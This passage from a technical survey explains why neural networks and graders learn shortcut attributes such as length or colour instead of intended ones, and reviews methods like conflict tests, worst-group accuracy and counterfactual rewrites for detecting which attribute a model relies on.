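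A linear network has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue here. Rescaling an attribute can only multiply that function by a constant, which does not affect the comparison, so the sensitivity is always zero. Theorem 3, that linear networks are unbiased, therefore follows almost automatically from the choice of measure. The eigenfunction, given in Theorem 1, weights each attribute's underlying value by $a^2\mu$. With scales 2 and 1 and equal means, the weights are in a ratio of 4 to 1, which gives the 80% and 20% in the worked example.

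A ReLU network has two relevant eigenfunctions, and rescaling an attribute can change the mix between them. In Theorem 4 the two sensitivities are equal up to the eighth derivative and first differ at the ninth:

$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2|=\frac{5670}{\lVert A\mu\rVert^{18}}(a_1a_2\mu_1\mu_2)^8\left(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2\right),$$

where $\lVert A\mu\rVert^2=a_1^2\mu_1^2+a_2^2\mu_2^2$. The sign depends only on the last bracket, so the network is more sensitive to the attribute with the larger product of scale and mean. For attributes with predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the less predictive one wins once its scale is more than 1.24 times the other's ($1.282/1.036$). The formula gives a direction and says little about size, since a difference that first appears at the ninth derivative could be very small. The proof also covers only very wide two-layer networks, replaces the ReLU kernel with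 a quadratic approximation, and assumes that inputs of the same class hardly vary.

In the experiments, single-hidden-layer linear networks came close to the ideal rule at every scale because the attributes were noisy, and noise gives the loss a unique best solution. Suppose length in the two-scale example is $2(y+e_1)$ and correctness is $y+e_2$, where $y$ is the label and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent errors with variance 0.01. Averaging two equally reliable measurements cancels some of the error, so the best linear rule takes equal contributions from both. This holds at any scale, because a smaller weight can compensate for a larger scale. With no noise, every split between the attributes is equally good, so the scales and the starting point determine which split gradient descent reaches.

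Gradient descent can take a long time to reach even a unique solution. In this example, it first fits the labels with a split close to 80/20, then drifts towards 50/50 about 300 times more slowly. A company that stopped training when the loss levelled off would get nearly the same grader as in the noiseless case. The drift is much faster when the attributes are as noisy as those in the experiments.

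### The dispute over margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked why classifiers use a shortcut attribute when the intended one predicts every label perfectly and the two disagree on some training inputs. They built inputs from the true label, a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and 298 columns of random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 such inputs classified them all correctly, with a loss of about $10^{-9}$. On new inputs, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the time when it did not. Unfinished training cannot explain this gap, because the training loss was almost zero.

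Puli and colleagues explain this by a tendency towards large margins. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of all solutions that give every example a margin of at least 1. A classifier that uses only the perfect attribute needs a weight of 1, so its sum is 1. A classifier that combines the shortcut with noise can have a smaller sum.

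Suppose 2,000 pairs of answers include ten conflict pairs, in which the longer answer is wrong. The length attribute is ten times as large as the correctness attribute, and each pair also has 1,000 irrelevant attributes, such as incidental choices of words. A weight of 0.25 on length gives a margin of 2.5 on ordinary pairs and −2.5 on conflict pairs. The grader can still get the ten conflict pairs right by memorising their irrelevant attributes. Raising each of their margins by 3.5 adds only about 0.12 to the sum of squared weights, because the change is spread over 1,000 attributes, and it shifts the other pairs' margins by a random amount of about 0.35. The sum is then about 0.19, less than a fifth of what judging by correctness would require. The memorised attributes don't help on a new conflict pair, so the grader judges it by length.

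The researchers proved that, with high probability, the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect attribute if conflict inputs make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise columns for each conflict input, and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples, as in the calculation above, so the usual explanation that the model is too large for its data does not apply. They also proved that a linear classifier with fewer weights than training examples must use only the perfect attribute if it gives every training example the same margin. They therefore proposed losses that penalise margins above a threshold.

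Lim and colleagues object that the bias can survive when training controls the margin. They consider the logistic loss with the same penalty on squared outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues used, $\frac{\lambda}{2}f^2$ for an output $f$, where $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. A very strong penalty keeps $f$ close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly a straight line, so for a label $y$ the total becomes

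$$\log 2-\frac{yf}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}f^2=\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(f-\frac{y}{2\lambda}\right)^2+\text{constant}.$$

This is a squared loss with smaller targets, so the classifier's boundary approaches that of a classifier trained on squared loss. Lim and colleagues show that such a classifier can still favour the shortcut.

In their formula, the amount of scatter within clusters is decisive. Suppose there are four clusters whose means have length 1 and are at right angles. Two clusters, each with 47.5% of the data, contain inputs on which the attributes agree, and the other two, with 2.5% each, contain conflict inputs. The weight on a cluster with share $\pi$ is $\pi/(\sigma^2+\pi)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each cluster. With $\sigma=0.05$, the weights are 0.99 for the large clusters and 0.91 for the small ones, and the classifier gets almost all inputs right. With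 $\sigma=0.3$, the weights are 0.84 and 0.22, and the classifier is right on 99% of the inputs on which the attributes agree but only 72% of the conflict inputs. Equal weights at this $\sigma$ would give about 95% on both.

However, the unequal weights are 97.5% accurate overall on data like the training data, compared with 95.2% for equal weights. Favouring one attribute in this example is a sensible response to the training distribution, like the ideal weight on length in the noisy grader. Puli and colleagues deliberately excluded this situation by making the intended attribute perfectly predictive and free of noise. In their set-up, with more examples than weights, squared loss has a single best solution that uses only the intended attribute, so a strong enough penalty on the output would remove the bias. The two results are compatible, and Lim and colleagues are right that large margins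 are only one cause. Which cause matters in a real dataset depends on how accurately the network can detect the intended attribute.

When two attributes are fully correlated, controlling the margin does not change how much the classifier relies on each. In the original two-scale example, every training input has the same margin whether the classifier uses length, correctness or a mixture. A penalty on the output would limit the size of that margin but leave the split between the two attributes at 80% and 20%.

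The word "margin" has two senses in this debate, which has caused some confusion. Puli and colleagues mean the output relative to the size of the weights. Pezeshki and colleagues also measured how far an input must move to cross the decision boundary, and found that ordinary training left this distance small. A network can have a large margin in the first sense and a small one in the second if it relies on an attribute that varies little in the input but strongly affects its internal activations.

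### A proof for a network that learns its own attributes

The kernel results assume that a network's internal attributes are nearly fixed, and the linear results assume that the attributes are given. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) avoid both simplifications in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained on the logistic loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a batch of examples instead of the whole dataset.

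Each input is a list of $d$ values, each either +1 or −1. The true label is $y=-x_1x_2$, the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, so it is +1 when they differ and −1 when they are the same. Neither value alone predicts the label, so the network has to learn the combination. The third value, $x_3$, is the shortcut and agrees with the label on all but a fraction $\lambda$ of inputs. The remaining values are random.

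The weights for the shortcut and for XOR both compound at similar rates, but the shortcut has a head start by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, or 100 when $d$ is 10,000. Gradient descent gives a unit in the network a clear push towards $x_3$ from the beginning, because $x_3$ correlates with the label on its own. The push towards XOR comes only from inputs that put the unit close to its switching point, and few do at the start. The network's predictions on typical inputs soon match $x_3$.

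For the rest of training, the growth of the shortcut weight $w_3$ follows approximately

$$w_3^{(t+1)}-w_3^{(t)}\approx\eta\,w_3^{(t)}\left(1-\lambda-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right),$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin that the shortcut produces on inputs where it agrees with the label. As $\bar\gamma$ rises, the learning signal on those inputs shrinks roughly as $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, and the growth of the XOR weights shrinks with it. This is gradient starvation in a network that is still forming its attributes.

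LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that after about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut is right and 0% on conflict inputs. The result holds with high probability for large $d$, provided that the starting weights and learning rate are small and the network's width is within certain limits. $\lambda$ must also be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so conflict inputs become vanishingly rare as $d$ grows. Finally, batches must be much larger than $d\log^6(d)/\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is the size of the starting weights. For $d=100$ and $\theta=0.01$, that expression is nearly ten billion. The researchers' simulations went through the same phases with the same $d$ and $\theta$ but batches of only 5,000, so the effect probably doesn't depend on batches as large as the proof requires.

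The theorem covers only a set amount of training. If the share of conflict inputs stays fixed, the bracket in the growth equation reaches zero at $\bar\gamma=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is 2.2 when $\lambda$ is 10%. Conflict inputs then push the shortcut weight down as hard as the other inputs push it up, and they keep supplying a signal for XOR. For an idealised single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut, which never happens without conflict inputs. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, their formula gives 13 units of time (steps multiplied by the learning rate) when 10% of inputs are conflict inputs, 59 when 1% are, and about 400 when 0.1% are.

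In simulations with a large enough fixed $\lambda$, some units learned XOR at around step 500, and the network eventually classified both kinds of input correctly. Other units kept the shortcut, so the network had separate parts for the two attributes. There is no complete proof for this case yet.

Li and colleagues assume that a network already contains separate subnetworks for the intended and the shortcut attribute, and model training on squared loss as a game between examples that reinforce one or the other. In this model, gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while SGD with small batches favours the intended attribute. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches also reduced the shortcut bias. These results conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's conclusion about SGD less than it seems, because the very large batches in the XOR proof make each step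 close to a step on the whole data distribution. Li and colleagues also found that adding random noise to the input images increased the shortcut bias, as the cluster formula of Lim and colleagues would predict.

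## Why simple attributes tend to win

Early in training, the XOR model relied more on the shortcut than on XOR because the shortcut was a single input value, while XOR combines two. The shortcut had no advantage in scale and was slightly less predictive than XOR. Researchers call this tendency to favour simpler attributes simplicity bias, though they don't all measure simplicity in the same way.

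### Colour, shape, scale and orientation

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested this tendency on dSprites, a set of small computer-drawn pictures of simple shapes. They added colour to the pictures and chose three values each of colour, shape, scale and orientation. In the training set the four attributes always changed together, so any one of them was enough to predict the label perfectly. The researchers then tested the networks on every combination of the values and counted how often the predictions matched each attribute.

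The researchers trained a fully connected network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. All three classified almost entirely by colour, though ResNet20 also responded a little to scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed the link between colour and label, the networks relied on scale more than any other attribute.

A second experiment used photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age agreed. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of the three dominated. No single attribute could explain why the networks were 100% accurate on faces where all three agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that an unlabelled attribute also played a part. Another possibility is that the networks combined the three attributes. With two classes, a majority vote among the three would always be correct when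 they agreed, but would match each attribute only 75% of the time when they varied independently.

To test how strongly training favours each attribute, the researchers prepared ResNet20 networks that each relied on one attribute. They added random changes of increasing size to the weights, then retrained the networks on the pictures in which all four attributes agree. Networks that had relied on colour returned to it even after large changes, while those that had relied on shape, scale or orientation shifted towards colour as the changes grew. By this test, colour had the largest basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which training reaches a given solution.

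The researchers also found a continuous path of weights from a network that used colour to one that used orientation, along which the training loss stayed close to zero. The networks along almost all of this path relied on colour, switching only near the orientation end. Solutions that used colour also lay in flatter regions of the loss than those that used orientation. However, networks don't always rely on the attribute with the flatter solutions. For faces, they relied more on gender than on age, although the loss rose more steeply around solutions based on gender.

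### Counting parameter settings

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference by how many settings of a network's parameters produce each rule. For example, in a network with 30 parameters, each either 0 or 1, judging by colour might require particular values for 10 of them and judging by shape might require particular values for 20. The colour rule would leave 20 parameters free, giving it $2^{20}$ settings, about a million, while the shape rule would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A random draw from all these settings would give the colour rule 99.9% of the time.

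The general version is an inequality from earlier theoretical work on why networks generalise:

$$P(f)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that randomly drawn parameters make the network compute the function $f$, and $a>0$ and $b$ are constants that do not depend on $f$. $\tilde K(f)$ approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, which is the length of the shortest program that computes it. The same bias may explain why networks do well on new data from the training distribution, where simple rules often hold, but it becomes a problem when the simple rule no longer holds.

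No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the researchers used a substitute. They trained ResNet20 networks of different widths on each attribute alone and recorded the fewest parameters a network needed to memorise the labels with less than 1% error.

| Attribute | Parameters needed | Rank by ResNet20's reliance | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
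| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The parameter counts rank the attributes in the same order as ResNet20's reliance on them, but the basin sizes put shape ahead of scale. This discrepancy is small, but four attributes are too few to establish a close relationship. None of the networks memorised orientation, so it may rank last partly because they could not learn it, and not only because they tend to rely on simpler attributes.

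The argument assumes that training resembles a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data. But gradient descent follows a path from its starting weights, and the scale of an attribute affects that path. When Hermann and colleagues amplified the shortcut attribute, networks relied on it more. The amplification did not change the complexity of the rule that used the attribute, since a network could compensate by changing the size of its weights. The inequality is also only an upper limit, so it makes complex functions rare but doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is common.

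Parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, partly because it depends on the type of network. ResNet20 applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it needs few parameters to detect colour anywhere. In a fully connected network, a single unit that takes a whole 64-by-64 colour picture as input has 12,288 weights, ten times the parameter count given for colour. Yet the fully connected network relied on colour as heavily as ResNet20 did.

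Some attributes have short programs but are hard to learn, such as Paren's odd-or-even bit strings. A program for such an attribute must specify the hidden half of the string, which takes about 8 bits of information for a string of 10 ($\log_2 252$) and 17.5 bits for a string of 20 ($\log_2 184{,}756$). The two programs are nearly the same length, but the attribute is much harder for a network to learn on the longer string.

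The count is also partly circular. The smallest network that training can get below 1% error may be larger than the smallest network that could compute the rule. The count therefore reflects how easily gradient descent learns the attribute, which is part of what it was meant to explain.

### Digits joined to photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by placing a handwritten digit from MNIST, the easy half, above a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, the hard half. One class paired a 0 with an automobile, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers learned to tell the classes apart perfectly. Randomly replacing the photographs barely changed their outputs, but randomly replacing the digits made their outputs unrelated to the labels.

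One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so it could have used them. But a classifier that already identifies every digit correctly can't become more accurate on these data by also using the photographs.

The researchers' synthetic data avoid this objection. Each input had 50 values. Any one of 49 of them predicted the label perfectly, but the class alternated across seven bands of the value, so a classifier needed six thresholds. The remaining value needed only one threshold and was right 95% of the time. Networks trained on the banded values alone reached 100% test accuracy. Networks trained with the simpler value as well reached only 94% to 95%, and randomising all the banded values made almost no difference to their accuracy. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not help.

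These networks reached 98.4% to 99.9% training accuracy, well above the 95% that the simple value could provide. They must have memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the banded rule that explained them.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version for a two-layer ReLU network whose input has one simple value, one value in three bands and $d-2$ values of noise. One class occupies the middle band and the other occupies both outer bands. As with XOR, the banded value therefore has no overall correlation with the label that gradient descent could use early in training. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the simple value are larger than those on the banded value by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$, and the banded weights have barely moved.

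### When the simple attribute leaves a choice

In the joined pictures, the digit determined every label. Du (2023), in *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees*, studied what happens when the digit only narrows four possible labels to two. Du combined the digit 1 with photographs of automobiles and cats, and the digit 2 with photographs of dogs and trucks. The label was the object in the photograph, so the photograph fully determined it.

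Du then tested a ResNet-18 on every combination of digit and photograph. It put 99.73% of pictures with a 1 into one of the two classes that had appeared with a 1 in training. It classified 99% of dogs with a 1 as cats, and most trucks with a 1 as automobiles. Its overall accuracy was 49.24%, but it distinguished vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time. The network behaved like a decision tree that splits first on the digit and then on the photograph.

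Du also reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the label and the photograph narrowed the options. The network then relied mostly on the digit. In a third dataset, a white patch in one corner narrowed the possible digits, and the digits narrowed the possible photographs. The network used the patch first, then the digit, then the photograph.

These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, because the photograph isn't needed when the digit alone determines every label. The network also used the complex attribute less than "most cats become dogs" might suggest. Within each digit, it only had to distinguish vehicles from animals, not cats from dogs. It learned this distinction, which the digit didn't provide. A rule that used only the digit and this distinction would score exactly 50% on Du's test.

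Something similar could happen to a grader that gives marks from 1 to 4. If long answers always got 3 or 4 in training and short ones 1 or 2, the grader might use length to choose between the top two marks and the bottom two, and correctness only to choose within each pair. A short, excellent answer would then get a 2. Du notes that such a clear hierarchy may be hard to see outside synthetic data.

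### Reading an attribute before training

Counting thresholds only works for attributes designed to have them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used a measure that works for any attribute with labelled examples. They passed pictures through a network with random weights and trained a linear probe, a small classifier, to predict an attribute from the network's internal activations.

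Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In two untrained image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. The researchers then trained networks on data in which two attributes agreed completely. After training, colour was much easier to read than shape when colour and shape had agreed. Shape was easier to read than texture when those two had agreed, which is the opposite of the usual preference in networks trained on ImageNet photographs. In some layers, the losing attribute became harder to read than it had been before training.

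This experiment measured what the networks encoded, but an encoded attribute may not affect the output, so a second experiment measured reliance directly. Each input was a list of 32 bits. Half the bits carried an attribute that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried an XOR-type attribute with a predictivity of 0.9. Once the easy attribute's predictivity reached 0.8, the network relied more on it than on the harder but more predictive one. The easy attribute was also more readable before training.

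The networks were able to learn the harder attribute, since they relied on it when the easy one was uninformative. But they trained on only 256 examples, and might switch at a different point with more data. Hermann and Lampinen suggest probing untrained networks to predict, with little compute, which attributes a trained network might use. This requires someone to have thought of the attribute and labelled it.

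### How pretraining changes what is easy

Engineers usually build a language grader by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. The attributes' order of difficulty may be quite different for this pretrained model than for one trained from scratch. Lim and colleagues found that pretraining changed the order for dogs and cats, making species more available than fur colour.

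*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts with a puzzle about BERT, an early pretrained language model. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two share all their words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, so BERT encoded the information it needed. Training also gave some incentive to use it, because in about 10% of the examples with this kind of overlap, the first sentence did not imply the second.

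The researchers proposed that the outcome depends on how easily the model can extract one attribute compared with the other. They measured this by minimum description length (MDL). A classifier receives labels for an attribute in blocks and predicts each block after training on the earlier ones. The total cost in bits is

$$\mathrm{MDL}=\sum_i-\log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block }i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct labels of block $i$. A coin-flip guess costs one bit per label and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. An attribute that the model learns quickly therefore has a low MDL. Dividing the shortcut's MDL by that of the intended attribute gives a ratio above 1 when the intended attribute is easier.

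In one test, a network without pretraining received lists of ten numbers, and the shortcut was whether the list contained a 2. When the intended attribute was whether the list contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples showed that a 2 alone was not enough. When the intended attribute was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when such examples made up a large part of the training set.

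Lovering and colleagues next fine-tuned pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of intended and shortcut attributes, and recorded how many counterexamples each model needed for a nearly perfect score. The rank correlation between the MDL ratio and this number was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Models tended to need fewer counterexamples when the intended attribute was easier, and when it was easier than the shortcut, they used it without any counterexamples.

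The researchers note that they did not establish that extractability causes reliance. Their measure involves updating all the model's parameters, unlike a probe on fixed activations, so it shows how quickly fine-tuning can teach the model each attribute. This is useful for prediction but reveals less about what pretraining contributed.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on roughly 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which a grammatical attribute, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", agreed with a surface attribute, such as whether the sentence contains "the". They then tested each model on sentences where the two attributes disagreed, to see which one it had learned to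 use.

Most models could learn each attribute when it was the only one that fitted the labels, even after little pretraining. But when both fitted, models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly relied on the surface attribute. Only RoBERTa-base regularly favoured grammar, and it still often used the surface attribute. Models with more pretraining also needed fewer conflict inputs during fine-tuning to switch to grammar. The 1-billion-word models switched when conflict inputs made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data, and the 10- and 100-million-word models switched between 0.3% and 1%. The 1-million-word models never fully switched.

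Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model learns to represent grammar long before it learns to prefer it. Passing a test on one attribute shows that a model can learn it, but Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that more pretraining may still make it easier to learn, which could explain the preference. RoBERTa-base also differed from the other models in its sources of text, and the models varied in size, so the amount of pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

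Among surface attributes, the models relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case, but most ignored sentence length, even without any conflict inputs. A very short program can count words, but RoBERTa receives text as pieces of words and would have to work out the count. An attribute that is easy to compute is therefore not necessarily easy for a model to use. However, the sentences came from templates, and a grader comparing a short answer with a much longer one has more obvious signs of length to use.

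Extractability also seems to matter when a model trains on rewards for its own outputs instead of labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the MDL method to GPT-2 models in this setting and reported the bias named in its title. In the sentiment tasks, the MDL ratio ranged from 0.19 to 5.64, so the experiments included shortcuts much easier to extract than the intended attribute and others much harder. The paper measured extractability only in the smaller of two GPT-2 models, so the explanation is less certain for the larger one.

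These language models are very small compared with current ones. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3, a family of open language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that share the same fine-tuning examples. In those examples, incidental attributes of a request correlated with particular styles of reply. The models learned to give shorter replies in Malay and Indonesian, to leave out the usual introductory line when a request contained "Write a Python function", and to use a certain format for mathematical solutions when the request included a character's backstory.

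The researchers measured how much each behaviour changed when they added its trigger to a request. All three models showed clear effects. The 8-billion-parameter model showed them most consistently, but there was no obvious trend with size. A fifty-fold increase in parameters did not stop fine-tuning from teaching these correlations. These results do not show that the models learned the correlations because they were simple, since the researchers did not compare each trigger with a harder attribute that fitted the same examples.

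## Finding the attribute in use from the model's outputs

Researchers detected Tülu 3's learned correlations by adding a trigger to a request and comparing the replies. Such tests only require sending inputs to a model and recording its outputs, so a company can use them on a model whose parameters it cannot inspect.

### Inputs on which the attributes disagree

In a conflict test, the tester runs the model on conflict inputs, labels every input twice, once by each attribute, and compares the model's accuracy on the two sets of labels.

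Scimeca and colleagues tested their networks this way. Suppose there are $K$ attributes with $L$ values each, and $X_{i_1,\dots,i_K}$ is a picture in which attribute $k$ has value $i_k$. The unbiased accuracy of a classifier $f$ for attribute $k$ is its average accuracy over all combinations of values when attribute $k$ supplies the labels:

$$\text{acc}_k(f)=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_K}\Pr\left[f(X_{i_1,\dots,i_K})=i_k\right].$$

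(The paper prints the divisor as $L^k$, presumably a misprint, since there are $L^K$ combinations.)

Take two attributes with three values each. In training, red squares have label 1, green ellipses label 2 and blue triangles label 3. A classifier that goes entirely by colour gives these answers to the nine combinations:

| | Square (1) | Ellipse (2) | Triangle (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
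| Green (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All nine answers are right when the labels are colours. When the labels are shapes, only the three on the diagonal are right, because the classifier gives the same answer across each row, and each row contains three different shapes. Its accuracy for shape is therefore 1/3, even though it ignores shape completely. With $L$ values per attribute, it is $1/L$. In the experiment with four attributes, the fully connected network and the vision transformer scored close to 100% for colour and 33.3% for each of the others.

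A score of 1/3 means little without the score for the other attribute:

| Classifier | Accuracy for colour | Accuracy for shape | Answers that match neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 9/9 | 3/9 | 0/9 |
| Colour, but shape when the picture is blue | 7/9 | 5/9 | 0/9 |
| Always answers 1 | 3/9 | 3/9 | 4/9 |

The answer grader has only two verdicts, so the corresponding figure is 1/2. If half the test pairs are conflict pairs, a grader that judges only by length picks the correct answer 50% of the time, which looks like guessing unless the company counts the conflict pairs separately.

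A conflict test shows which attribute a model follows, but not whether the model follows that attribute more than the optimal classifier would. Testing this requires a measure such as Hermann and colleagues' shortcut bias.

### Conflict cases already in the data

If the two attributes are only partly correlated in a dataset, the tester may not need to build new inputs. The tester can divide the existing test data into groups by label and shortcut attribute, then report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

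Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs: 480 cows on grass, 480 camels on sand, 20 cows on sand and 20 camels on grass. A classifier correctly labels 475 photographs in each of the large groups, 8 of the cows on sand and 12 of the camels on grass. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but its worst-group accuracy, for cows on sand, is 40%.

The small groups make this measure imprecise. If a model classifies 8 of 20 examples correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on that group runs from about 19% to 64%. Taking the lowest of several noisy accuracies also underestimates the true lowest accuracy on average, even if the model does equally well on every group.

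Worst-group accuracy may be low for reasons other than reliance on the shortcut. If photographers usually see cows on sand from far away, those cows will be small in the image and hard for any classifier to identify. With the answer grader, short correct answers may mostly come from difficult questions and so be harder to grade. Worst-group accuracy compares different inputs, which may differ in more than the attribute used to group them. It also requires someone to record the shortcut attribute for every test input, and it can't be computed when the two attributes are fully correlated, because the conflict groups are then empty.

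### Changing one attribute of one input

Editing an input, as in padding an answer to see whether its grade rises, avoids comparing different inputs and measures reliance directly. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, applied this idea to reward models, which are graders trained on pairs of responses in which people or models marked the better one. If $R$ is the reward for a response $Y$ to a prompt $X$, they want to know

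$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\left[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\right],$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same response with and without the attribute. ATE stands for average treatment effect, a term from statistics.

Without editing the responses, comparing the average rewards of long and short ones can't show whether the grader relies on length. In each of the company's 1,000 pairs, the longer answer is also the correct one, so a grader that scored only correctness would still give long answers a higher average reward.

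Reber and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite each response with the attribute reversed and nothing else changed. The main problem is that GPT-4o also changes other things, such as correcting spelling mistakes without being asked.

They demonstrated this with film reviews and an attribute that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, when the spelling mistakes are what lower it.

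The solution is to rewrite the text a second time, reversing the first change. The second rewrite starts with a vowel, like the original, but has correct spelling. Its reward was also −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero because GPT-4o corrected the spelling in both.

More generally, suppose the reward is a sum $g(w)+h(\xi)$, where $w$ is the attribute under test (1 or 0) and $\xi$ stands for everything that rewriting may change by accident. For a response that starts with $w=1$, the two comparisons measure

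$$\begin{aligned}\text{original}-\text{rewrite}&=g(1)-g(0)+h(\xi)-h(\xi'),\\ \text{second rewrite}-\text{first rewrite}&=g(1)-g(0)+h(\xi'')-h(\xi').\end{aligned}$$

If accidental changes follow the same distribution in both directions, $h(\xi'')$ and $h(\xi')$ have the same average and cancel. The original $h(\xi)$ has no matching term to cancel it. Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the correct average if accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward adds to that of the attribute.

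As the researchers misspelled more of the words, the estimates from a single rewrite and from the unedited reviews moved further below zero, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero. But the spelling test suits the method particularly well, because GPT-4o corrects spelling when rewriting in either direction. In a second test, the researchers measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier while making long reviews in the evaluation data increasingly positive. The double rewrite's estimate again stayed steady near zero. The single rewrite's estimate was also close to zero, but drifted as the correlation grew.

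The researchers then applied the method to several leading reward models. The estimated effects of length were much smaller than those found by comparing unedited responses, and the researchers suggest that reported "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of that comparison. One reward model was designed to reduce length bias, among other faults, but the method showed less improvement over an earlier model than comparing unedited responses did.

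The size of the length effect is uncertain because the method records length only as "longer" or "shorter", so a small effect may partly reflect a small change in length. In one example, a list of advantages of solid-state drives had a reward of 0.134 at first, 0.174 after GPT-4o lengthened it and 0.163 after GPT-4o shortened it again. The double rewrite reduces the apparent effect of length from 0.040 to about 0.01. But the shortened list still had an explanation added to its first item, originally "Smaller form factors available", so the method compared a long response with a fairly long one.

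Some edits also make no sense. When asked to make neutral questions about folding clothes sound negative, GPT-4o produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples of the rewritten text to catch such cases, but acknowledge that judging an edit's quality is subjective.

### Edits written by people

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid crowdworkers to write the edits instead. The workers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different, which gave 15,089 texts in total. Five other people judged each text's opinion of every aspect and its overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

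The researchers fine-tuned BERT to predict the star rating and measured how its prediction changed when an aspect went from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Change in people's rating (stars) | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of figures as well aligned, and the attributes fall in the same order in both. But for service, BERT's prediction changed about 45% more than people's ratings did, and for ambiance, 37% more. Averaging over different reviews could explain part of the gap, but a classifier may rely on the right attributes and still give some of them too much weight.

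The dataset was mainly meant to test methods that estimate these effects without seeing the edited text. Six methods predicted how BERT's output would change for each edit, and the researchers compared the predictions with the actual changes. Some use BERT's internal activations, and another is the simple comparison of averages that Reber and colleagues criticise.

Only two of the six methods matched a simple baseline on any measure of error. To estimate the effect of better food on a given review, the baseline finds a different real review with good food and the same opinions on the other aspects, then subtracts BERT's output for the given review from its output for the one with good food. The baseline had some advantages, because several of the methods had no information about the direction of the edit or the other aspects of the review. Even so, a plausible explanation of a model's behaviour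 can be quite wrong about how the output changes when someone edits the input.

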